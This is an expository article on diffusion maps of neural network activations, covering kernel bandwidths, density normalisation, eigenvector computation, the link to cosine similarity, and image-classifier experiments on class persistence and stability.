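# Diffusion maps of neural network activations: diffusion time, eigenvalue spectra and the comparison with cosine similarity

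## Activations as points and the random walk built on them

A diffusion map describes the shape of a set of data points. It defines a random walk on the points, in which a step to a near neighbour is likely and a step to a distant point is very unlikely. It then uses the eigenvectors of the table of step probabilities as new coordinates for the points. An eigenvector is a vector that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Two points are close together in the new coordinates when walks starting from them tend to finish in the same places. Ronald Coifman, Stéphane Lafon and colleagues at Yale published the method in 2005 and 2006 as a general tool for data analysis. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, using as data points the network's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes between its input and its output.

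A diffusion map analyses existing points, unlike the more famous diffusion models in machine learning, which generate images or text. Image diffusion models learn to remove noise from a picture step by step. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion language models as reconstructing masked pieces of text in parallel.

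### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so activations can lie near each other, form clusters or follow a curve.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. This vector is usually called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token alone. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the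 sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

These vectors have from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. Google's small model Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192, according to *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals*, an undated essay that applies diffusion maps to both.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses h_p(x; θ) for the residual-stream activation at token position p of input x in a model with parameters θ. This vector depends on the position, the text, the parameters and the layer. The same word therefore has different activations in different sentences. For example, "May" the month and "may" the verb can start from nearly the same embedding and end up far apart, because the layers mix in information from the surrounding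 tokens.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. One could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. This makes it unwise to interpret the 57th number in the list on its own. Distances and angles between activations are safer to interpret because rotation doesn't change them.

### What one point can stand for

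Running a network on n inputs and recording the activation at one layer for each input gives a cloud of n points. The next layer gives another cloud, with the same inputs arranged differently. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* (Reddy, 2026) builds a separate random walk on each layer's cloud. Each point is an image classifier's activation for one picture from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs.

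A prompt has one activation per token, so working with text also requires choosing what each point represents. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* uses three kinds of point. In its experiment on the months of the year, each point is a whole prompt, represented by the activation at its last token. The author made the prompts by filling 30 templates with each of the 12 months. In its experiment on personas, each point is a single token, and the cloud is a random sample of 3,000 tokens. That experiment also has 21 points that are averages, each the mean of all the activations recorded while Llama 3.1 70B played one role. An average need not match any actual activation.

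A point can also represent something larger or smaller than a single input. Reddy averages the step probabilities over all pictures with the same label, which gives a walk between classes, with a probability of moving from "cat" to "dog" in one step, for example. This is a fair summary of a single step, but it can be inaccurate over several steps unless all pictures in a class share the same probabilities of moving to each class.

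*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) uses one point for each hidden unit (one entry in a layer's list of activations) at each stage of training. The PHATE visualisation method starts from the same kind of random walk, and its plots show units moving closer together or farther apart as the network learns. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extends this approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

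Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, treat parts of the model as points. Each point is one of 11 sites in the computations of one layer. They compare sites using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.

The choice of what each point represents determines what a diffusion map can show, so two studies can both report "the diffusion map of a language model" and make almost entirely different claims. If the points are tokens, the map shows which tokens are near each other. The study by Lee and colleagues instead compares parts of a network, so nearness in its map doesn't show whether the model treats two prompts alike.

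### Distance, cosine similarity and principal components

The most familiar measure of the distance between two activations x and y is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, written ‖x − y‖. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) describes StructLens, a tool for language models that uses this distance to join the hidden states at each layer into a tree.

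Interpretability research uses cosine similarity at least as often. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write texts whose activations in another model have as high a cosine similarity as possible with a chosen direction.

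Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the two can disagree about which of two neighbours is nearer. If x = (1, 0), y = (3, 0) and z = (1, 1), then x has a cosine similarity of 1 with y and about 0.71 with z, which makes y the nearer neighbour. But z is nearer by Euclidean distance, because it is 1 away from x and y is 2 away.

The disagreement disappears once every vector has length one. Expanding the square gives

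‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y

and when both lengths are 1 the dot product is the cosine, so

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

The distance always falls as the cosine rises, so the two measures rank all pairs of points in the same order, from most to least alike. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32, and a cosine of 0 corresponds to a distance of about 1.41.

*Geometric diffusions as a tool for harmonic analysis and structure definition* (Coifman, Lafon and colleagues, 2005) already used this identity when it introduced diffusion maps. It starts with points of unit length and links two points whenever their dot product exceeds 0.95. It then replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth weight, written both as a function of the dot product and as a function of squared distance. For unit vectors, a full table of cosine similarities therefore contains all the information needed to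 build a diffusion map. Anything the map adds to the cosine similarity of two points must come from the walk, which depends on the positions of all the other points.

*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* offers an argument for discarding the length of activations, which is that modern transformers apply a rescaling step that places representations on a sphere. The argument is good but incomplete, because in the common design the rescaling applies only to the copy of the vector that a layer takes as input. The vector in the residual stream keeps its length, and the longer it is, the less its direction changes when a layer adds an update of a given size.

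Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for visualizing such a cloud. It finds the straight direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Projecting the points onto the first two gives a flat map. In *An Introduction to Diffusion Maps*, de la Porte, Herbst and colleagues (2008) note that the main drawback of PCA is that the map is linear, while many real data sets lie along curved shapes.

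Like PCA, a diffusion map uses the eigenvectors of a matrix, but its matrix has an entry for each pair of points, while PCA's covariance matrix has an entry for each pair of coordinates. For 3,000 tokens from Llama 3.1 70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates, the random walk's matrix has 3,000 rows and the covariance matrix has 8,192.

### The diffusion map, step by step

Three points are enough to follow the whole calculation with numbers. Let A, B and C lie on a straight line, one unit apart.

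The first step turns distances into weights by means of a kernel, a function that is large for near points and close to zero for far ones. The usual choice is the Gaussian:

K(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / ε)

The bandwidth ε sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. With ε = 1.44, A and B get a weight of 0.5, and so do B and C. A and C are twice as far apart and get only 0.0625, an eighth as much. Each point has weight 1 with itself. Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, require only that the kernel be symmetric and never negative. They regard it as the analyst's prior definition of "near", to be chosen to suit the application.

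Papers scale the bandwidth ε by different constants. Coifman and Lafon divide by ε, Reddy divides by 4ε, and Nadler, Lafon and colleagues, in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck Operators*, divide by 2ε. A bandwidth of 1 in Coifman and Lafon's convention is therefore 0.25 in Reddy's and 0.5 in Nadler's, so a value taken from one paper may need converting before it is used in another's formula.

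Next come the row sums:

d(i) = Σⱼ K(i, j)

A point in a crowd has a large row sum and an isolated point has one close to 1. In the example B, with a neighbour on either side, has 2, and the two end points have 1.5625 each. (Many analysts first divide the kernel by a power of the local density, to weaken the pull of crowded regions.)

Dividing each row by its sum turns weights into probabilities:

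P(i, j) = K(i, j) / d(i), or in matrix form P = D⁻¹K

where D is the matrix with the row sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. P is the Markov matrix of the random walk. Its entry P(i, j) is the probability that a walk now at i will be at j after one step, and every row adds up to one. The kernel was symmetric, but P in general is not: the step from A to B has probability 0.32 and the step back has 0.25, because B has more total weight to share out.

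The walk can also stay at its current point, and in the example it does so about half the time or more. Reddy removes these self-steps before averaging over classes because they would make every class look more self-contained than it is.

Now one needs the eigenvectors of P. Asymmetric matrices are awkward to handle numerically and can have complex eigenvalues, so the usual route goes through a symmetric relative of P:

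S = D^(−1/2) K D^(−1/2), with entries S(i, j) = K(i, j) / √(d(i) d(j))

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If v is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, then ψ = D^(−1/2) v is an eigenvector of P with the same eigenvalue. The check takes one line:

Pψ = D⁻¹K D^(−1/2) v = D^(−1/2) S v = λ D^(−1/2) v = λψ

So a program can solve the easy problem and then divide each entry of v by the square root of that point's row sum. Here is the full result for the three points.

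| Point | Row sum | P to A | P to B | P to C | ψ₀ | ψ₁ | ψ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5625 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| C | 1.5625 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 | −1.28 | 0.80 |
| Eigenvalue | | | | | 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The eigenvector ψ₁ orders the points along the line, and ψ₂ separates the middle from the ends. The signs are arbitrary, so a solver could also return ψ₁ with A negative and C positive. Anyone who follows a coordinate from layer to layer therefore has to align the signs first.

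The first eigenvector, ψ₀, is the same for every point, and this is true of any data set. Multiplying P by a column of ones just adds up each row, each row adds up to one, and the column of ones comes back unchanged. It is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, whatever the data look like. A coordinate on which all points agree cannot tell any two of them apart, so Coifman and Lafon leave it out and count from ψ₁. (They assume that the walk can get from any point to any other. Where it cannot, the eigenvalue 1 occurs more than once.)

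The first eigenvector of P is constant, but the corresponding eigenvector of S is proportional to the square root of the row sums, so it varies with how crowded each point's surroundings are. The 2005 paper by Coifman and colleagues builds its map from S and keeps this first eigenvector, while the 2006 paper uses the eigenvectors of P and drops the constant one. Code that skips the division by √d(i) therefore computes something closer to the 2005 map, and its first coordinate partly measures density.

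Last come the coordinates themselves. Each eigenvector is multiplied by its eigenvalue to the power t, where t is the number of steps the walk takes:

Ψₜ(i) = (λ₁ᵗψ₁(i), λ₂ᵗψ₂(i), …, λₖᵗψₖ(i))

At t = 1 point A has the coordinates (0.77, 0.14), B has (0, −0.23) and C has (−0.77, 0.14). The scaling gives straight-line distance on the new map a definite meaning. Nadler and colleagues prove that, with all the non-constant eigenvectors in place, it equals the diffusion distance Dₜ, which compares where t-step walks from the two points end up:

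Dₜ(i, j)² = Σᵤ (Pᵗ(i, u) − Pᵗ(j, u))² / π(u)

The entries of Pᵗ are the t-step transition probabilities. The weight π(u) is the row sum of u divided by the total of all row sums. It is also the share of time a very long walk spends at u. For A and B at t = 1, both sides of the equality equal 0.73.

The equality requires the division by π(u), which the primer by de la Porte and colleagues omits from the definition. Without it, the sum for A and B is 0.23 and the equality fails. Nadler and colleagues state that their theorem needs this weight. The equality also depends on the scale of the eigenvectors. Here each eigenvector ψ is scaled so that the average of ψ(i)², weighted by π, is 1.

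### Where the method came from

The foreword to the *Special issue on diffusion maps* (2006), where Coifman and Lafon's paper appeared, traces the work to a seven-year search on behalf of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, for mathematical ideas that would cut the cost of extracting information from massive data sets. In one demonstration, Coifman and Lafon used an unordered set of pictures of the word "3D" seen from different angles. The first two eigenvectors arranged the pictures by their two angles of rotation, which were not part of the algorithm's input.

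Laplacian eigenmaps, an earlier related method by Mikhail Belkin and Partha Niyogi, assign similar coordinates to strongly linked points. These coordinates are the eigenvectors of P when P is built without density normalisation. Diffusion maps also scale the eigenvectors by λᵗ, which gives a distance that can be interpreted in terms of the random walk.

Spectral clustering uses such eigenvectors to divide data into groups. In the simplest case, it puts points with a positive value of ψ₁ in one group and points with a negative value in the other. Nadler and colleagues justified clustering by straight-line distance in these coordinates on the grounds that this distance approximates diffusion distance.

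Isomap also aims to measure distance along a curved shape, but it uses the length of the shortest path through neighbouring points. A few stray points can create a short cut that greatly reduces this length. Diffusion distance uses all paths of a given length, so Coifman and Lafon expect it to be less sensitive to noise.

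## Choosing neighbours and correcting for density

A random walk on activations depends on which points count as near and on how densely points are packed in each region. The bandwidth sets how near is near enough, and the density exponent α can offset differences in density. Studies of neural networks choose these settings differently, and the choice can change the resulting map.

### Three operations called normalisation

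Papers on diffusion maps use "normalisation" for three separate operations. The table lists them in the order an analyst applies them.

| Operation | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | x becomes x / ‖x‖ | Distance depends only on the angle between vectors |
| Density normalisation | K(i, j) becomes K(i, j) / (q(i) q(j))^α | Crowded regions attract the walk less |
| Row normalisation | Each weight becomes a share of its row's total | Weights become step probabilities |

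Here q(i) is the sum of row i of the kernel, written d(i) in the three-point example. It estimates how densely points lie around i.

Only row normalisation is compulsory, because without it there is no random walk. It divides every weight in a row by the row's sum, which leaves their proportions unchanged. This can look like a density correction because the sum is larger in dense regions, but if a dense group of points holds nine tenths of the weight around a point, nine tenths of the steps from that point still go to the group.

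The recipe in *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* combines length normalisation with row normalisation and has no separate density correction. Reddy keeps the activations' lengths and compares three values of α. Reddy also subtracts the mean activation from every point, which would change cosine similarities but doesn't affect Euclidean distances.

### Fixed bandwidths and concentrated distances

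The simplest kernel uses the same bandwidth ε everywhere. If ε is too small, each point is connected only to itself and the walk never moves. If ε is too large, all pairs have nearly the same weight and the walk is about equally likely to jump to any point. The range of useful values in between may be narrow in high dimensions, because most pairs of points are almost equally far apart.

The choice of ε can sharply change how often the walk moves. For example, a cloud of 3,000 random unit vectors in 8,192 dimensions has the same number of points and dimensions as the token cloud from Llama 3.1 70B. The squared distance between two of these vectors averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. At ε = 0.25, in Coifman and Lafon's convention, a point's weight with each of the other 2,999 points is about 0.0003. These weights add up to about the point's weight with itself, so the walk moves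 on half of its steps. Halving ε makes it move on about one step in 3,000, and doubling ε makes it move on 98% of steps. In all three cases, when the walk moves, its destination is close to random.

In real activations, unlike random directions, related tokens lie much nearer to each other than unrelated ones do, so the kernel has structure to detect. The results can still be sensitive to the bandwidth, though. Cheng and Wu (2020), in *Convergence of Graph Laplacian with kNN Self-tuned Kernels*, warn that a bandwidth is hard to choose, and can strongly affect the results, when the data have many dimensions or uneven density. The bandwidth matters less for small, low-dimensional data. Nadler, Lafon and colleagues (2008), in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Reaction Coordinates of Dynamical Systems*, used four measurements per flower to separate two species of iris, with 50 flowers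 each. They misclassified about six to eight flowers at each bandwidth they tried.

A common rule of thumb sets ε from the median distance between points. Reddy's reference bandwidth gives two points at the median distance a weight of 0.37, and the finest bandwidth in that study, a quarter of the reference, gives them 0.018. The rule makes clouds of different sizes comparable, but it doesn't guarantee a useful walk. For the random vectors above, it would give ε = 2, and the walk would be almost equally likely to move to any point next.

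Berry and Harlim (2014), in *Variable Bandwidth Diffusion Kernels*, test an automatic alternative from earlier work, which tracks the average of all the kernel weights as ε grows. For N points, the average starts near 1/N, when only each point's weight with itself counts, and ends near 1. In between, it should grow in proportion to ε^(m/2), where m is the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape (one for a circle, two for the surface of a sphere). The method picks the ε at which the logarithm of the average rises fastest against the logarithm of ε. The slope there should be about m/2, so it also gives an estimate of m. On 1,500 points around a circle, the slope was about 1/2, the correct value for m = 1.

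The amount of data an analysis needs depends more on the intrinsic dimension m than on the length of the activation vectors. In Cheng and Wu's theory, with the best settings, the error in one overall measure of how smoothly a function varies over N data points shrinks like N^(−1/(2 + m/2)). Halving that error takes 8 times as many points when m = 2 and 128 times as many when m = 10.

### Adaptive bandwidths and nearest-neighbour graphs

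A fixed bandwidth that suits a dense region will isolate the points of a sparse one. An adaptive kernel, also known as a self-tuning kernel, gives each point its own scale ρ(i), usually based on the distance to its nearest neighbours:

K(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (ρ(i) ρ(j)))

Suppose two points are 0.2 apart. Their weight is 0.018 in a dense region where ρ = 0.1 and 0.78 in a sparse region where ρ = 0.4, so the same distance gives a much stronger connection in the sparse region.

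Berry and Harlim compared fixed and adaptive bandwidths on points spread along a line according to a bell curve. They tried to recover an eigenfunction (the continuous counterpart of an eigenvector) whose exact formula they knew. With 2,000 points, a carefully tuned fixed bandwidth worked. With 20,000 points, no fixed bandwidth gave a reasonable answer, while the adaptive kernel worked over a wide range of settings. More data made the fixed kernel worse because a larger sample reaches further into the tails, where points have almost no neighbours within a fixed distance.

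Deleting the outliers worked poorly because removing just 316 of 100,000 points created an artificial edge that distorted the eigenfunction. Berry and Harlim extrapolate that a fixed kernel would need about 60 million points, after deleting outliers, to match the accuracy of the adaptive kernel with 1,000. Cheng and Wu prove that where data are sparse, the random error grows for a fixed kernel but not for a self-tuning one. On images of handwritten digits, they also found the self-tuning kernel more stable where samples were sparse.

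*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* uses an adaptive kernel. For each token i, it finds the 64 nearest neighbours and sets ρ(i) to the median distance to them. Pairs outside these neighbourhoods get weight zero. The paper then averages the kernel with its transpose, so a pair keeps half its weight if only one of the points is among the other's nearest neighbours.

If a point has many identical copies, the distance to its nearest neighbours is zero and such kernels divide by zero. Most language models compute a token's activation only from that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same words have identical activations for those words. The essay's author removes duplicates, defined as points less than 0.0000001 apart, before building the kernel.

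A hard k-nearest-neighbour graph replaces the smooth weights with 1 for each point's k nearest neighbours and 0 for all other points. In a directed graph, point i can link to point j without a link back. An undirected graph usually links two points if either is among the other's k nearest. These graphs are far smaller than the full matrix, which has nine million entries for 3,000 points, whereas a directed graph with 64 neighbours per point has 192,000 links. However, a slight movement of a point can abruptly add or remove a neighbour.

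### The density correction and its limit

In the density-normalised kernel, K(i, j) / (q(i) q(j))^α, the density at the starting point, q(i), appears in every entry of row i and cancels when the row is rescaled to sum to 1, so only the density at the destination, q(j), affects the transition probabilities. Setting α = 0 applies no correction, and a larger α reduces the chance of moving to a point in a dense region.

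Suppose, for example, that a dataset contains one point B and nine identical copies of a point A. Each point has weight 1 with itself and with any identical copy, and the weight between B and each copy of A is 0.2. The row sum of B is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the row sum of each copy of A is 9 + 0.2 = 9.2.

At α = 0, the chance of stepping from B to some copy of A is 1.8 / 2.8, or 0.64. At α = 1, we divide B's weight with each copy of A by 9.2 and B's weight with itself by 2.8. (We also divide all of these weights by a further 2.8, but this cancels when we convert them to probabilities.) The copies of A then have a combined weight of 0.196, compared with 0.357 for B, so the chance of stepping to A falls to 0.35.

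| Probability of a step from B to A | One copy of A | Nine copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| α = 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| α = 1 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The correction is only partial, since a complete one would bring the probability back to 0.17, the value for a single copy. This is because the copies of A also raise the density estimate at B, from 1.2 to 2.8, so the formula reduces B's weight with itself as if B were also in a dense region. With 100 copies of A, the probability is 0.95 without the correction and 0.81 with it.

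A narrower bandwidth helps because the density estimate at each point then depends less on the other point. Halving ε reduces the weight between A and B from 0.2 to 0.04. With nine copies, the probability is then 0.26 at α = 0 and 0.05 at α = 1, which is close to the 0.04 for a single copy.

This is why the mathematical results describe a limit in which the number of points grows and the bandwidth shrinks. They assume that the points lie on a manifold, a smooth shape that looks flat at close range. Let f be any smooth function on it. One step of the walk replaces the value of f at a point by an average over the point's neighbours. After rescaling by ε and a constant, the change in f approaches

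Δf + 2(1 − α) ∇f · ∇q / q

Here q is the true density from which the data are drawn. The first term, Δf, is the Laplacian of f, which compares the value at a point with the average around it. On a curved shape it is called the Laplace–Beltrami operator, and on its own it describes heat spreading evenly over the shape. The second term is a drift. The vector ∇q / q points in the direction in which density rises fastest, so a positive coefficient makes the walk drift towards denser regions.

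The formula follows from a short calculation. Dividing by q^α at the destination has the same effect as sampling the data with density g = q^(1−α) in place of q. A narrow kernel average of f with density g differs from f by a multiple of

(Δ(fg) − f Δg) / g = Δf + 2 ∇f · ∇g / g

Since g is a power of q, ∇g / g equals (1 − α) ∇q / q, which gives the coefficient above.

Nadler and colleagues single out three values of α:

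- **α = 0** gives the ordinary random walk, with drift coefficient 2. In the long run, a region twice as dense as another of the same size receives four times as many visits. They recommend this setting for finding clusters, because the walk tends to stay in dense regions.
- **α = 1/2** gives coefficient 1, and the denser region receives twice as many visits. If the data come from a physical system that moves downhill on an energy surface under random knocks, this walk reproduces the system's own long-run dynamics.
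- **α = 1** removes the drift, and both regions receive equally many visits. The limit is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, so the map reflects the shape of the data and not how densely the sample covers it.

The interpretation at α = 1/2 does not apply to activations, because they are not states of such a physical system. For activations, the choice of α depends on whether the density is meaningful. In an experiment with 30 templates for each month, the density reflects the experimenter's design, which is a reason to prefer α = 1. In a random sample of tokens from ordinary text, the density partly reflects how often the model produces each kind of activation, and an analyst may want to keep that information.

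The limit also requires many points, a narrow bandwidth and data that lie on a smooth manifold, and these conditions are hard to check. Nadler and colleagues warn that the choice of bandwidth and kernel can be crucial for a finite data set, even though the kernel's exact form stops mattering in the limit. With a few thousand points in thousands of dimensions, the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but may not give its size accurately.

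### What adaptive bandwidths change

Plain row normalisation, with a fixed bandwidth and α = 0, reaches the Laplace–Beltrami operator only if the density is uniform, because only then is ∇q zero. One might hope that an adaptive bandwidth removes the problem, since it already responds to density. It changes the drift without generally removing it. Berry and Harlim derive the limit for a kernel with local scale ρ:

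Δf + 2(1 − α) ∇f · ∇q / q + (m + 2) ∇f · ∇ρ / ρ

The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is proportional to q^(−1/m), so it shrinks as density rises. Substituting this distance for ρ turns the last term into −(1 + 2/m) ∇f · ∇q / q. At α = 0 the total drift coefficient is therefore 1 − 2/m, compared with 2 for a fixed bandwidth.

Ting, Huang and Jordan (2011), in *An Analysis of the Convergence of Graph Laplacians*, derive the same coefficient by a different method and find that it also applies to undirected nearest-neighbour graphs. They show that with row normalisation alone, the whole expression is multiplied by q^(−2/m), because steps are shorter in dense regions. Berry and Harlim remove that factor by dividing by ρ² at each point.

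| Construction | Drift coefficient | For m = 2 | For m = 10 | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bandwidth, α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Fixed bandwidth, α = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Fixed bandwidth, α = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Directed k-nearest-neighbour graph | 2 | 2 | 2 | q^(−2/m) |
| Undirected k-nearest-neighbour graph | 1 − 2/m | 0 | 0.8 | q^(−2/m) |
| Self-tuning Gaussian kernel | 1 − 2/m | 0 | 0.8 | q^(−2/m) |

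For data with ten intrinsic dimensions, a self-tuning kernel thus behaves roughly like a fixed kernel with α a little above 1/2. The drift vanishes only when m = 2, and even then the extra factor remains. When m = 1 the coefficient is −1, so the walk drifts away from dense regions, which Ting and colleagues call surprising. In one of their examples, a nearest-neighbour graph gave a badly distorted map of a flat sheet of points bent into three dimensions, with few points near the edges. Reweighting the links by estimated density largely repaired the map.

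*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* claims that the Markov matrix converges to the Laplace–Beltrami operator even on a non-uniformly sampled manifold. The essay's recipe uses only an adaptive kernel and row normalisation, so by the results above, the matrix converges to that operator under uniform sampling but not in general. Nobody has shown that tokens from Llama 3.1 70B uniformly cover a manifold. The essay's maps may still be useful, but they reflect both the shape of the activation cloud and its density.

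Adding α = 1 to that recipe would not fix it. An adaptive kernel is wider in sparse regions, so points there have about the same row sums as points elsewhere, and dividing by those sums changes almost nothing. Berry and Harlim first divide each row sum by ρ(i)^m, which turns it back into an estimate of density. With that estimate and a nearest-neighbour scale, α = 1 would overcorrect, while α = 1/2 − 1/m removes the drift.

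This correction requires the intrinsic dimension m, which is difficult to estimate from noisy data. Cheng and Wu offer a way round it. They combine an adaptive kernel with a separate density estimate in a form that recovers the Laplace–Beltrami operator without knowing m. (Their own α is a power of the local scale and not of the density, so its values don't match those above.)

### Class persistence in image classifiers

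Reddy's experiments show how much bandwidth and α matter, though only for image classifiers and one-step walks. Reddy trained three copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on each of CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The networks correctly classified 95.3% of test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 78.6% for CIFAR-100. Reddy recorded activations after the first layer and after each of four later stages, using 100 pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for CIFAR-100.

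Reddy fixed the kernel's bandwidth within each cloud at 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reference value from the median rule. The reference was recomputed for every layer, so a cloud that only expands from one layer to the next gives the same walk. The main measure is class persistence, the probability that a step from one picture leads to another picture of the same class, averaged over classes.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
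|---|---|---|
| Persistence if steps ignored class | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Persistence after the first layer, finest bandwidth | 0.148 | 0.023 |
| Persistence after the last stage, finest bandwidth | 0.718 | 0.137 |
| Leakage after the last stage, finest bandwidth, α = 0 and α = 1 | differ by about 0.005 | 0.874 and 0.770 |
| The same leakage comparison at the median bandwidth | differ by about 0.002 | differ by about 0.002 |

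Persistence rose with depth in both data sets. It also rose at the broader bandwidths, although the walks there made more long jumps between classes. The persistence figures in the table are averages over five random selections of pictures for each of the three networks. On CIFAR-100, results varied more with the selection of pictures than with the choice of network, which is a reason for caution about maps built from a single small sample.

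The low figure for CIFAR-100 can arise without heavy overlap between the classes. Each picture has 19 others of its own class and 1,980 from other classes. At the finest bandwidth, a picture at the median distance has weight 0.018, so if we roughly assume that all 1,980 are at that distance, their weights add up to 36. Persistence would then be only about 0.34 even if all pictures of a class had identical activations. The corresponding ceiling for CIFAR-10 is about 0.86. A persistence value therefore depends on the bandwidth and the number of classes as well as on the network.

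Steps that left a class tended to go to a similar one. In the last stage for CIFAR-10, they most often linked cats with dogs and airplanes with ships. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. Steps that changed class stayed within the superclass 1.34 times as often as expected by chance after the first layer, and 2.07 times as often after the last stage.

Changing α affects the leakage, the share of steps that change class once the walk has settled into its long-run distribution. At the finest bandwidth on CIFAR-100, full density correction lowered the leakage from 0.874 to 0.770. The change was tiny everywhere else in the table. This may be because dividing by the row sums has little effect when they are almost equal. Reddy measured their standard deviation within a class, as a fraction of their mean, and found 0.62 for CIFAR-100 at the finest bandwidth, 0.21 at the median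 bandwidth, and 0.10 for CIFAR-10 at the finest bandwidth.

Seeing little change when α varies at a broad bandwidth is weak evidence that the data have uniform density, because a broad kernel averages over so many points that real differences in density disappear from the estimate. Testing whether density matters requires repeating the comparison at a fine bandwidth.

Reddy also derives what bandwidth does in an idealised case where each class forms a round Gaussian cloud with the same variance σ² in every direction. The average weight between classes with centres μₐ and μ_b, relative to the average weight within a class, is then

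exp(−‖μₐ − μ_b‖² / (4(ε + σ²)))

The bandwidth and the variance enter only through their sum, so widening the kernel blurs the classes exactly as extra noise in the activations would. Once ε is far below σ², narrowing it further hardly separates the classes any better. (The same model gives the eigenvalues of the walk between classes in closed form.)

Reddy also measured how much the class probabilities of individual pictures differ from their class average, on a scale from 0 to 2. After the last stage, the mean difference at the finest bandwidth was 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and 0.26 for CIFAR-100. It fell to 0.06 and 0.04, respectively, at the median bandwidth. Since it never reached zero, the walk between classes is only approximate over several steps.

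### Stability under small changes

A map is of little use if tiny changes in the activations redraw it. Reddy proves that a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth rules out sudden jumps. Suppose every point lies within distance R of the origin and no point moves by more than η. Then the absolute changes in any row of step probabilities add up to at most

(4R / ε) e^(R²/ε) η

The proof bounds the change in each weight, then uses the lower bound e^(−R²/ε) on the weights to keep the row sums away from zero. The result guarantees continuity, but the constant is often too large to be informative. For vectors of length one and ε = 0.25 in Reddy's convention, it is about 870. If every point moves by 0.001, the bound then allows a row to change by up to 0.87, when the largest possible change is 2. At ε = 0.1 the constant is close to 900,000.

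Reddy's other bound uses the local spread of the data. If the points move continuously, the rate at which each row changes is at most the product of 2/ε, the speed of the fastest point and the typical length of a step from that row's point. This bound is more useful where a walk takes short steps, because distant points then don't affect it.

Hard nearest-neighbour graphs, by contrast, can change abruptly when points move slightly. If no point moves by more than δ, no distance changes by more than 2δ, so a point keeps the same k neighbours if neighbour k + 1 is more than 4δ further away than neighbour k. If the two are equally far away, an arbitrarily small movement can swap them. Near-ties are common when distances are concentrated. Among the 3,000 random vectors described earlier, the distances from any one point all fall within a range of about 0.05, so the average gap between successive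 neighbours is about 0.00002.

Reddy tested the difference by adding random noise to the activations after the last stage. The noise ranged from 0.2% to 5% of the typical distance between points, with ten random draws for each network. Reddy then measured how much probability moved between classes in two walks, one using the Gaussian kernel at the finest bandwidth with α = 0 and the other using a directed graph with 20 neighbours.

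The nearest-neighbour walk changed 4.2 to 6.8 times as much as the Gaussian walk on CIFAR-10 and 27.6 to 40.4 times as much on CIFAR-100. Both walks changed little in absolute terms. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour walk moved about 1.1% of its probability and the Gaussian walk moved 0.04%.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of smooth weights. The Gaussian walk's low persistence on CIFAR-100 suggests that it spreads each step over far more than 20 pictures, and averaging over more neighbours makes any walk steadier. A fairer test would give both walks the same effective number of neighbours. The theory still gives good reason to expect some advantage from smooth weights, since only the hard graph can change abruptly.

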